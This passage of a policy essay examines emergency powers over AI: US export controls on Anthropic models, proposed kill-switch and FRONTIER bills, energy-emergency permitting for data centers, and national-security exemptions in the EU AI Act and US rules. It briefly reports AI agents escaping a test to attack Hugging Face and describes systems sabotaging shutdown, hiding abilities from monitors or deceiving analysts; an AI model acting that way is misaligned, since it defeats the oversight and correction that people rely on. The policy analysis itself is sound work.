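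Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, thought the government had at least a plausible legal framework. The breadth of the order would have been harder to defend than the theory behind it, since Commerce used a rule about military intelligence in a few named countries to restrict every foreign person. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that Legion dropped its suit after access returned. The controls lasted 18 days and changed how a developer released its model, but no court had time to rule on the theory or the breadth of the order, so Commerce could use the same theory again.

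### The emergency economic powers law

A president who wants to restrict a model might instead be able to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Trump cited in his August emergency over the power grid. After declaring an emergency under the act, a president can investigate, regulate, block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The Treasury already uses it to keep some cloud services from Russia.

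On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the law does not authorize tariffs. The six justices in the majority reasoned that Congress had listed many specific powers without mentioning tariffs, and that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. Three of the six also relied on the major questions doctrine and wrote that it has no exception for emergency statutes. The other three thought the ordinary meaning of the text was enough, so the part of the opinion about the doctrine did not have a majority.

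The ruling probably leaves a president free to use the law to bar foreigners from an AI model, because such a ban is a prohibition, which the law expressly mentions, whereas a tariff is a tax. But the three justices who used the major questions doctrine were also suspicious because no president in almost fifty years had read the law to allow tariffs. A president who used the law to shut down an American model for Americans as well as foreigners would invite the same suspicion.

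The law has other limits. It covers only property with a foreign interest, and an American's use of an American model will often involve none. Congress has also barred presidents from using it to control "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The emergency has to concern a threat that comes mostly from abroad. A foreign spy stealing a model would qualify, but a misaligned model built in California probably would not. The law would be just as hard to use for loosening control, since none of its listed powers plainly covers waiving a state disclosure law or a developer's release gate.

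### Licensing by request

On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned an open release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

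In August, officials finished the voluntary framework that the June 2 order called for. The White House said the framework was on schedule but did not disclose its contents or who had reviewed it, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026).

| Action in 2026 | Effect on AI companies | What outsiders could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2 | Invited them to share models early | Read it and criticize it |
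| Letter to Anthropic, June 12 | Took two models off the market | Sue on limited grounds |
| Request to OpenAI, June | Delayed a broad release by about two weeks | Very little, since there was no order to challenge |
| Framework, August | Set unpublished terms for early access | Ask to see it |

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to an unofficial licensing system. Adam Conner writes there that after what happened to Anthropic, every developer knows the consequences of refusing a request. He worries that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a new model, or hold back a competitor of a company his family has invested in. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something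 similar.

The administration says companies cooperate by choice. The White House says that, unlike President Biden, it works "hand-in-hand with American industry", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that a Commerce spokesman told Bloomberg the department had kept America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security". But when the controls ended, Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", which suggests more than voluntary cooperation (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

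Conner is right about the pressure, though two releases in one summer are weak evidence of a system. The events of June were in some ways worse than licensing, because a licensing law would normally set a published standard, require reasons for a refusal and allow an appeal. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, complained on LinkedIn of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported.

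A secret approval process can still stop a dangerous model, but officials can also use it to let through a model they want, and nobody outside would know which they had done. That summer, the same administration was citing national security as a reason to loosen limits. On June 5 Trump told the national-security agencies to speed up their use of AI and make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, though he also required those models to be reliable and controllable. In September the Justice Department backed OpenAI in a copyright case, arguing that legal rules that hold back the AI industry "threaten national security".

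On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for evaluators inside the labs and coordinated checks on new capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea that day, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026). The White House's accord with the industry followed on September 29.

### Two bills to put the power in law

Perez surveyed forty AI laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping an AI system, and none fully explains when the system may start again. Congress has not passed any such law, but members introduced two bills on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

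The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to cut off users and shut down their systems. The secretary of homeland security could order a company to do so after a "covered incident", which includes a system sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its abilities or actions from monitors, or pursuing a goal nobody intended. The term also covers unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage. Unlike the June letter, the bill specifically targets misaligned AI.

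The bill includes safeguards, but they are incomplete. An order must be proportionate to the incident, and the company must tell users about it where practicable. The secretary must report each order to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and 60 days to challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The order stays in force while the secretary reconsiders, and the request is considered denied if the secretary doesn't answer within five days. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The bill doesn't make orders expire, so Ackerman's worry about open-ended emergencies would apply to it.

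The bill also has two gaps. It excludes incidents during "structured testing", and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test. The government could argue that the test stopped being structured once they reached the open internet, but the wording leaves room for dispute during an emergency. The second gap is that the bill covers only companies that sell access to their systems and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A secret government project would fall outside it, and so would a new company that kept its model to itself, unless the secretary widened the definition.

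The FRONTIER Act is broader and would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, as well as its deployment, if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* gives the threshold as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage. Because the trigger is a risk, the secretary could act before a disaster, but officials would also have more room to exaggerate the danger. Licensed independent verifiers would continually assess the largest developers.

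In exchange, the bill would override state laws that impose new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers, according to BillTrack50. That could displace much of the AI legislation that California, New York and Illinois have passed. States would keep their consumer protection powers. If Congress passed the bill, one federal department would hold the emergency power, and states would lose some of the laws requiring disclosures that could inform its use.

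Senator Mark Warner's bill, the Secure AI Development Act, would replace the voluntary access in Trump's order with a mandatory NSA review, backed by penalties.

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, the Democrat who wrote the Kill Switch Act with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, said in August that it had to pass "this year", according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

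Democrats won both chambers in November and will control the committees from January. Conner wants them to prioritize hearings on the Fable order and the GPT-5.6 delay. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects AI to lead the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Legislation will be harder because Trump can veto a bill that limits his discretion, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him. A committee can subpoena the August framework without his signature, though the administration could fight the subpoena in court.

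## Energy emergencies and permits for AI data centers

The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 applied to models that Anthropic had already released. A government can also use emergency powers earlier, while a developer is still looking for electricity to train its next model. A large data center's wait for power often depends on distant infrastructure, such as a gas pipeline, a transmission line or an old power plant about to close. Each of these has its own permits and reviews. If officials skip some of those steps because the country is short of energy, they may speed up the data center without making any decision about AI.

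### The energy emergency of January 2025

President Trump declared a national energy emergency on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. In Executive Order 14156, *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (Federal Register, 2025), he blamed an unreliable grid, "dangerous State and local policies" and the demand for energy "to power the next generation of technology". He did not mention data centers by name.

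The declaration told federal agencies to identify the emergency powers they already had and use them for energy projects. It did not waive any permits itself. Its definition of energy covered oil, gas, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat, hydropower and critical minerals, but left out wind and solar. That omission is strange for an order about an electricity shortage, and it supports critics' view that the emergency was mainly a way to favor fossil fuels.

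Senate Democrats forced a vote on ending the emergency in February 2025 and lost. In January 2026 Trump extended it for another year in a notice published in the Federal Register (2026).

### Reviews in weeks instead of years

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires a federal agency to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. The shorter kind of study, an environmental assessment, can take a year or more, and a full impact statement normally takes about two years, according to Holland & Knight's *DOI Implements Unprecedented 14-Day NEPA Review Process Under National Energy Emergency EO*.

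In April 2025 the Department of the Interior, which manages much of the government's land, cut the time for environmental reviews of energy projects to about 14 days for the shorter study and 28 days for a full impact statement. The department's *Alternative Arrangements for NEPA Compliance* (2025) lets officials finish the shorter study without asking for public comment. For a full impact statement, they have to hold a public meeting and take written comments, usually for about ten days, but they don't have to publish a draft.

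A company has to request the fast review, and the Department of the Interior's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) confirms that projects already in the ordinary queue can switch to it. A senior official must record how the project addresses the emergency. The company still has to obey the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act, and state and local environmental laws. A gas project on federal land could therefore get its NEPA review in a month and then wait much longer for a state permit.

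The fast reviews last as long as the emergency, so Trump's renewal of the emergency extended them too. Columbia Law School's *Interior Clears a Path for Fossil Fuel Development without Environmental Review* (2025) predicted that opponents would challenge individual approvals as arbitrary. NEPA is valuable because it makes officials look at a project's harm and listen to people who know the area, even though it does not forbid harmful projects. Most of that value is lost if outsiders first see the environmental study when the decision is final.

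Water permits also have an emergency procedure, though it has made less difference than early headlines suggested. A company that fills in wetlands or streams needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers under section 404 of the Clean Water Act. The Daily Reporter (2025) explains that the ordinary procedure includes public notice, a comment period and an environmental study, and that in an emergency the Corps can use "special procedures" that its regulations don't spell out.

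According to ArentFox Schiff's *US Army Corps Issues First Section 404 Permit Under New Expedited Procedures*, the Corps recognizes an emergency only if waiting for an ordinary permit would put lives at unacceptable risk, lead to major property losses, or cause serious economic harm that is sudden and that nobody foresaw. Electricity demand that builds for years as data centers open doesn't obviously meet any of these conditions.

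The Environmental Integrity Project's *Trump Orders Hundreds of Energy Emergency Permit Reviews* found that the Corps had nevertheless listed 688 pending applications under "energy emergency" by February 13, 2025. These included more than 60 for pipelines and gas-fired plants and some for solar farms, which Trump's definition of energy left out. S&P Global's *US Army Corps moves to expedite energy permits* (2025) reported that some of the projects had been waiting for years. The Corps then said it was still evaluating which projects qualified.

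The Detroit District set a 15-day comment period and aimed to decide within 30 days. But according to ArentFox Schiff, the Corps did not issue its first section 404 permit under the emergency procedures until October 29, 2025. That permit was for a new stretch of Enbridge's Line 5 oil and gas pipeline, and it came about six months after the Corps agreed to expedite it. Bloomberg Law's *Army Corps Expedites Hundreds of Projects Under Trump Order* (2025) reports that an Army official told senators in September that the administration had delivered close to 800 permits. If ArentFox Schiff's date is right, those 800 must have gone through other procedures.

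### Keeping old power plants open

The Federal Power Act leaves states to decide which power plants to build and which to close. Section 202(c) of the Act lets the energy secretary override them briefly during a war, or in an emergency such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of electricity. An order that conflicts with environmental law can last at most 90 days, but the secretary can renew it.

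Since May 2025, the Department of Energy has used section 202(c) to keep power plants from retiring. Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) lists affected coal plants in Washington, Indiana, Michigan and Colorado. In the first half of 2026, Utility Dive counted six plants totaling about 4,300 megawatts and found that the department had not let any order lapse.

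The oldest case is the 1,407-megawatt J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan. Its owner, Consumers Energy, spent several years planning to close it and replace it with other sources. In 2022 the company and state regulators concluded that closing it would not threaten the grid and could save customers $600 million through 2040, according to Canary Media's *Trump cites ‘emergency’ to keep Michigan coal plant online into winter*. The regional grid operator also approved the plan.

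| Date | What happened at Campbell |
|---|---|
| 2022 | The company and state regulators find that the plant can close safely |
| May 23, 2025 | The Department of Energy issues its first emergency order, to last until August 21 |
| May 31, 2025 | Planned closing date |
| August 20, 2025 | Second order |
| February 17, 2026 | Fourth order |
| May 19, 2026 | Fifth order, to last until August 16 |
| September 11, 2026 | An appeals court rules that the first order was unlawful |
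| November 13, 2026 | Seventh order, to last until February 12, 2027 |

The ordinary process took years, but the emergency process required only a signature, which came eight days before the Campbell plant was due to close. If the seventh order runs its full term, a power meant for short crises will have kept the plant open for more than 20 months. Walton (2026) reports in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order* that Consumers Energy says it has spent over $300 million keeping the plant open and wants to recover its costs from electricity customers.

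The department's case for the orders has some merit. For the first order, it cited a warning from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets grid reliability standards, that the region faced an elevated risk of outages that summer. In the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026), Energy Secretary Chris Wright credits plants like Campbell with preventing blackouts and probably saving lives during the previous winter's storms. Earthjustice, which represents some of the challengers, disputes the need for the plant in *Trump Administration Loses First Court Case Challenging DOE Orders for Coal Plants* (2026), saying that nobody needed Campbell's electricity at any point in the first year. Each account comes from one side of the case.

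The court mostly avoided that argument by asking who should deal with such a risk. In the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote for three judges that section 202(c) is a last resort. The two subsections before it help states and utilities plan their own supply and let them ask federal regulators for help. She concluded that the department can step in only when a risk of substantial harm needs immediate action "by DOE in particular, as opposed to by the states". Michigan had planned for Campbell's closure and could respond if the plan went wrong.

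*Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running* (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026) describes the ruling as the first defeat for the coal orders. But the order that the court struck down had expired more than a year earlier. Challengers have to ask the Department of Energy to reconsider an order before they can sue over it, and the department can take longer to answer than the order lasts. The department's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026), dated January 21, 2026, answered objections to the August 2025 order about two months after that order had expired. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, has had to file new objections of around 90 pages to later orders.

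The seventh order came two months after the ruling. In *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*, Howland (2026) reported on December 8 that the same court had refused to overturn its decision. Under the law, the seventh order is no harder to issue than the first, a weakness Ackerman would recognize.

States are also challenging the emergency declaration itself, in *Washington v. Trump*. While considering the government's request to dismiss the case, the judge said it raised the problem of "a single executive directive that sets in motion hundreds of agency decisions", according to Law360's *States' Suit Over Trump Energy EO Sparks Broader Questions*. A court can review the directive before anyone has shown exactly how it affected them, or review hundreds of decisions one at a time. Reviewing the decisions individually is slow, as Campbell shows, and the states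 may not win every time. In another dispute, a federal judge endorsed the restart of a pipeline over California's objections, according to Law360's *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States*.

### Defense money for energy

In 2026 the administration also turned to the Defense Production Act. Congress had set aside $1 billion for purchases under the Act in its July 2025 budget law, with almost no instructions about what to buy. In April 2026 Trump signed formal findings that natural gas, grid equipment and oil refining, among other things, were essential to national defense, which made them eligible for the money.

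Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists some of the results:

- up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal-fired power plants
- up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in Oakland, California
- up to $50 million for transmission lines that should add about 290 megawatts of capacity in Virginia and West Virginia
- $42 million for the Constitution Pipeline, which would carry gas to New York despite opposition from state officials.

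Defense Production Act funding weakens Congress's control over spending, because a presidential finding can turn an ordinary energy project into a defense project. The funding doesn't cancel any permit. In September Trump also let the interior, commerce and energy secretaries each use the Act to prioritize energy orders without one another's agreement (*Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026)).

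### The data-center order that needed no emergency

Only one of the main federal measures is about data centers themselves, and it doesn't rely on an emergency. Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23, 2025. It covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with the power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that supply them.

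A data center that uses federal money or land may ordinarily need a NEPA review. The order asks agencies to write "categorical exclusions", which exempt a whole class of projects from detailed review because such projects normally do little harm. It also presumes that federal funding for less than half of a project's cost does not trigger a review. Agencies are to study the effects of common construction work on endangered species once for the next ten years, instead of site by site. The Environmental Protection Agency is to rewrite rules under the Clean Air Act and other laws to speed up permits.

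These changes have no end date. The emergency reviews at Interior will lapse if a president ends the energy emergency, but an exclusion written under this order stays until an agency repeals it or a court strikes it down. These changes may last longer than the emergency reviews, and a search limited to declared emergencies would miss them. But agencies must make them under ordinary law, which gives opponents a clearer basis for suing than a claim that the president has misjudged a crisis.

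### The turbines in Memphis

xAI found a faster route than any of these. In the summer of 2024 it opened a data center called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, before the local grid could fully supply it, and made up the difference with gas turbines. A company normally needs an air permit before it runs turbines of that size. The Shelby County Health Department took the view that xAI didn't, because the turbines were temporary and would stay for less than 364 days.

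The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the civil-rights group NAACP in the dispute, argued that no such exemption applied. In the spring of 2025 it counted 35 turbines from the air, with a combined capacity of about 420 megawatts. In July 2025 the county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines with a combined capacity of 247 megawatts. By then xAI had been running turbines without a permit for about a year. The company later installed more turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where the dispute continued.

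In Memphis, xAI and the county relied on a generous reading of an ordinary exemption, not on an emergency power. That reading probably sped up xAI's data center, one of the largest AI data centers in the world, more than the national energy emergency has sped up any other.

### The votes of November 2026

Local voters have been harder to bypass. On November 3, 2026, they voted against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states that would restrict construction. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

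Local zoning survived as a check because the emergency declaration gave federal officials no power over it. However, zoning has much less force on federal land, including military bases, where Executive Order 14318 directs the interior, energy and defense departments to find sites for data centers and their power supplies. A developer can also move to a county that wants the tax revenue.

### Does faster building make misaligned AI more dangerous?

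None of these permits depends on whether a model is safe, so they affect the risk from misaligned AI mostly by delaying training. When a developer waits longer for power to train its next large model, researchers have more time to find ways to detect misalignment, and legislators have more time to write rules.

Suppose a developer has to wait a year for the electricity it needs to triple its number of chips. Suppose also that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, the low end of the range Barnett reports. After a year, the developer could do roughly nine times as much with the new chips and three times as much without them. The delay would slow the developer, but research would continue, and at the high end of Barnett's range the delay would hardly matter.

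Permitting is also a clumsy way to slow AI development. A wetlands permit slows a careful developer as much as a reckless one, and the Memphis case suggests that permits may slow the careful one more, since a company willing to run its turbines first and argue about permits later gets its chips working sooner. If only American projects wait, the delay may also help a foreign rival, which is what defenders of speed worry about most. For someone concerned only with misaligned AI, I think a mandatory month-long safety test would be more useful than a year of disputes over coal plants.

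Permit files are among the few public records of where the largest data centers are and how much power they use. Barnett's plan for restraining AI depends on governments knowing where the chips are. A government that builds data centers on closed military sites and shortens public review makes that plan harder to carry out, at least for anyone outside the government.

The Department of Energy's orders also affect what counts as an "emergency". The department argued that a long-term rise in demand, which the state had years to plan for, justified an emergency order, and it issued another after a court rejected that argument. If officials also treated the AI race as an emergency and could waive a required pre-release check for 90 days at a time, a court ruling sixteen months later could not undo the publication of any model weights released during the first order.

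## National-security exemptions in AI laws

The Department of Energy has to sign a new order every 90 days to keep the Campbell coal plant open, and Michigan can challenge each one. A national-security exemption, a clause that keeps military, defense or intelligence uses outside a law at all times, needs no renewal, and officials often don't have to tell anyone they are relying on it. An exemption can remove a safety test for as long as the law lasts, rather than for the few months an emergency waiver might.

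Exemptions also fall outside the main remedy that reformers propose for emergency powers. Under Ackerman's proposal, an emergency ends unless legislators keep voting to extend it by increasingly large majorities, but an exemption stays in force without any renewal vote.

### What the EU AI Act leaves out

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, exempts AI systems that companies or governments supply or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers private contractors as well as armies. The Act doesn't define national security.

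Two other articles deal with emergencies, and they are much stricter. A high-risk system, such as one that helps the police assess evidence, normally has to go through a conformity assessment before a company sells it, to establish whether it meets the Act's requirements. Article 46 lets a national regulator allow the system into use earlier for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life. The regulator must first conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, and the permission lasts only while the assessment continues. The regulator must also inform the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. In an urgent case, the police can start using the system and request permission afterwards, but if the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results.

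Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans the police from using live facial recognition and similar tools in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack. A judge or an independent authority, not the police, has to approve each use. In an urgent case the police may begin without approval if they request it within 24 hours, but if it is refused they have to stop and delete the data. One weakness is that the Act sets no deadline for ruling on the request.

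Neither article covers the evaluations and incident reports that the Act requires from providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Act has no emergency clause for those duties. A government that wanted to use a frontier model in a crisis without the evaluations and reports would therefore have a reason to label the use as national security, and the label would not expire when the crisis ended.

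The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change any of the three provisions. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The duties for uses such as hiring and policing now start on December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products start on August 2, 2028. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the amendments also ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, starting on December 2, 2026.

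An ordinary amendment delayed the Act's high-risk duties, and until they start, regulators have almost nothing to waive under Article 46, the Act's emergency clause. The amendment has therefore set aside more of the Act than that clause could have. It did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, which matter more for misaligned AI.

### One model, two customers

The Act's recitals, which guide courts but don't bind them, cover systems that have both civilian and security uses or move from one to the other. A general-purpose model that a European developer sells to both banks and a national intelligence agency would be an example of a system with both uses.

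| What happens | Duties under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| The developer offers the model on the EU market | Publish a summary of the training data; for the most capable models, also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
| A bank uses it to decide who gets a loan | High-risk duties from December 2027, including human oversight |
| The intelligence agency uses it to choose whom to watch | None; only national law and other EU law can apply |
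| The agency lends its system to the police, who use it to profile burglary suspects | The Act applies again, and the police must make sure the system complies |
| The developer builds a version for the agency alone | None for the finished system; unclear for the underlying model |

The last case is unclear because the exemption mentions only "AI systems", while the Act's list of who it covers names general-purpose models separately, as INNOQ's *Article 2* shows. On a literal reading, a developer that sold a model only to a spy agency would still have to evaluate the model and report incidents. The agency's government would reply that another sentence of Article 2(3) protects its national-security powers, whatever kind of body it entrusts with the work. A government that trained a model for its own spy agencies would probably avoid these duties, since they fall on providers that place a model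 on the market.

If a bank and a national-security agency run the same model weights and the model begins to deceive the agency's analysts, the bank's copy probably has the same flaw. But the Act doesn't require the agency to report the problem, and the developer, which must report serious incidents, might never hear of it. Anthropic, for example, could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. The exemption therefore affects civilians too, because a flaw in a product they use every day can go unreported.

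### A treaty with a wider exemption

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Governments that join agree to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or their contractors use AI. They don't have to apply the convention to activities related to protecting their national security interests, and it doesn't cover national defense.

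That wording is broader than the EU's, since an activity can be related to national security and serve other purposes too. The convention still requires security activities to respect international law and democratic institutions. But states already have most of those obligations, and the requirement doesn't give any outside body a new power to check a model.

### The American rules

Civilian agencies in the United States follow AI guidance from the White House budget office that does not cover national-security systems. Those systems have separate rules, which President Trump replaced on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, and its associated guidance. That guidance had banned some uses of AI, such as taking humans out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and had required agencies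 to assess the risks of other uses.

In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House called the Biden memorandum outdated and complained of "ideological mandates". The privacy group EPIC replied in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new memorandum pays lip service to civil liberties and gives agencies little information on how to protect them.

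Trump's memorandum requires national-security agencies to use reliable and controllable models and test them rigorously, and it holds commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use. It gave officials 90 days to issue a classified annex and a governance policy that follows the civilian rules as far as appropriate. But it creates no right enforceable in court, so its standards depend on the executive's willingness to police itself. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, titled his analysis "Trump's National Security Memo on AI Is All About Trust" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

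Agencies must ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on. Commanders have good reason to want this, because a supplier could otherwise switch off a system in the middle of a battle. But a developer that found a dangerous flaw in its model, such as misalignment, would need the agency's approval before it could withdraw or repair the military copy.

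As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can make an exception for up to a year and must report it in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days.

### Skipping the review of an autonomous weapon

The U.S. Department of Defense has its own approval process for weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before troops use it. They must verify that commanders can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, that tests cover realistic conditions, including an enemy's countermeasures, and that those tests have shown engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves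 in unintended ways.

The senior review is a better safeguard against a weapon with a misaligned model than anything in the EU AI Act, but many systems don't go through it. Some defensive weapons that work under an operator's supervision are exempt. The directive also doesn't cover autonomous cyber capabilities, so it requires no approval for an AI agent that breaks into enemy networks on its own. This is the military use most similar to what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

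In cases of "urgent military need", any of four officials who would otherwise take part in the senior review can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive it. The 2023 text doesn't define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts, or require anyone to carry out the review later. The directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply under a waiver, but senior officials no longer have to confirm that the testing was adequate.

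Trump's memorandum lets an agency keep an uncooperative software supplier for one year and requires it to report the exception to the White House. Oddly, the directive sets no time limit or White House reporting requirement on a waiver for a weapon that no senior official has reviewed.

Outsiders can't tell how often the Pentagon uses the waiver. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that a spokesperson refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon, and its *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found that the department still disclosed little. Members of Congress have drafted a provision that would require the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees of a waiver within 30 days, though a weapon could be used in combat before then. According to AGORA,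 a database of AI laws and policies, the notice would have to give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration, and could include a classified annex.

The June memorandum also required Defense Secretary Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to him about the danger of a rushed revision. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

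The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put the review process into law, which would stop a defense secretary from abolishing it by rewriting a directive. Its draft defense bill would also require that operators be able to intervene or shut a weapon down, create a record of failures and near misses, and forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. But the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the Pentagon has proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would oversee the testing.

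### California and New York

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act has a general exclusion like Article 2(3). A developer that meets their thresholds has duties under both laws even if its largest customer is the Pentagon.

The exceptions in California's SB 53 and New York's Act are narrower. SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect national security if it explains the redaction where it safely can and keeps the full version for five years. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, which could matter a good deal. If such a contract forbade the company to disclose how a model performed in classified work, the company could argue that it no longer had to report a failure in that work to California. New York's Act also allows redactions, including for information that other laws require a developer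 to keep secret.

US states had less need than the EU to exempt intelligence agencies and the military from their AI laws, because the US Constitution already prevents states from regulating the federal government directly. A federal laboratory that trained its own frontier model would not have to comply with California's or New York's AI laws.

### The arguments for and against

Governments have a plausible case for exemptions. A public record of how an intelligence agency chooses its targets would help those targets avoid surveillance. Under the EU's treaties, national security is the "sole responsibility" of each member state, so European legislators had legal as well as political reasons not to regulate it. An agency's own overseers may also understand its systems better than a civilian regulator would, and Directive 3000.09 shows that internal rules can be demanding.

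Secrecy is a reason to restrict who sees the information, but it doesn't justify excluding every outsider. The AI Act already lists high-risk systems used by police and border authorities in a non-public section of its database. Similarly, a regulator with security clearance could examine an intelligence agency's model. Internal oversight is also useful, but it has limits. Under Directive 3000.09, the people who run the review can ask a colleague to waive it.

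Critics object that exemptions give the least outside scrutiny to the systems whose failure could do the most harm. The EU AI Act covers a model that sorts loan applications but not one that helps choose military targets or attack foreign networks, even though the latter would have more chances to cause a catastrophe if it were misaligned.

The state also has considerable influence over where the boundary lies. In the Verfassungsblog post *The AI Act National Security Exception*, Vogiatzoglou warns that national security, which the Act excludes, is hard to separate from public security, which it covers. France's domestic security agency, the DGSI, both gathers intelligence and investigates crimes. If it uses facial recognition in a train station to look for a terrorist, whether the 24-hour rule applies depends on how the agency describes the operation.

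### What the EU's judges said about "national security"

The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar boundary on October 6, 2020, in two judgments about phone and internet records. *Privacy International* concerned British orders that made telecom companies hand over records in bulk to the intelligence agencies. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws that made companies keep everyone's records in case investigators needed them. Several governments argued that EU privacy law did not apply because the purpose was national security.

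The Court disagreed. It held that a national-security purpose does not by itself take a measure outside EU law. If a government collects the data with its own equipment, EU privacy law for telecom companies doesn't apply. If it orders a company to store or hand over data, the company must still follow that law, and judges can review the order. Vogiatzoglou suggests that a future ruling might bring the scope of the AI Act into line with these judgments.

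The judgments undercut the claim that the treaties forced the EU to write such a broad exemption, but they probably don't invalidate the exemption itself. The privacy law in those cases excluded activities of the state, and the Court contrasted it with an older data law whose exclusion applied regardless of who handled the data. The AI Act's exemption, which covers any "type of entity," is closer to the older law, and the EU's legislators are free to regulate less than the treaties allow. The Court is more likely to read "exclusively" strictly and hold that developers keep their duties for the underlying model. That would preserve the evaluations and incident reports, the parts of the Act most likely to reveal misalignment.

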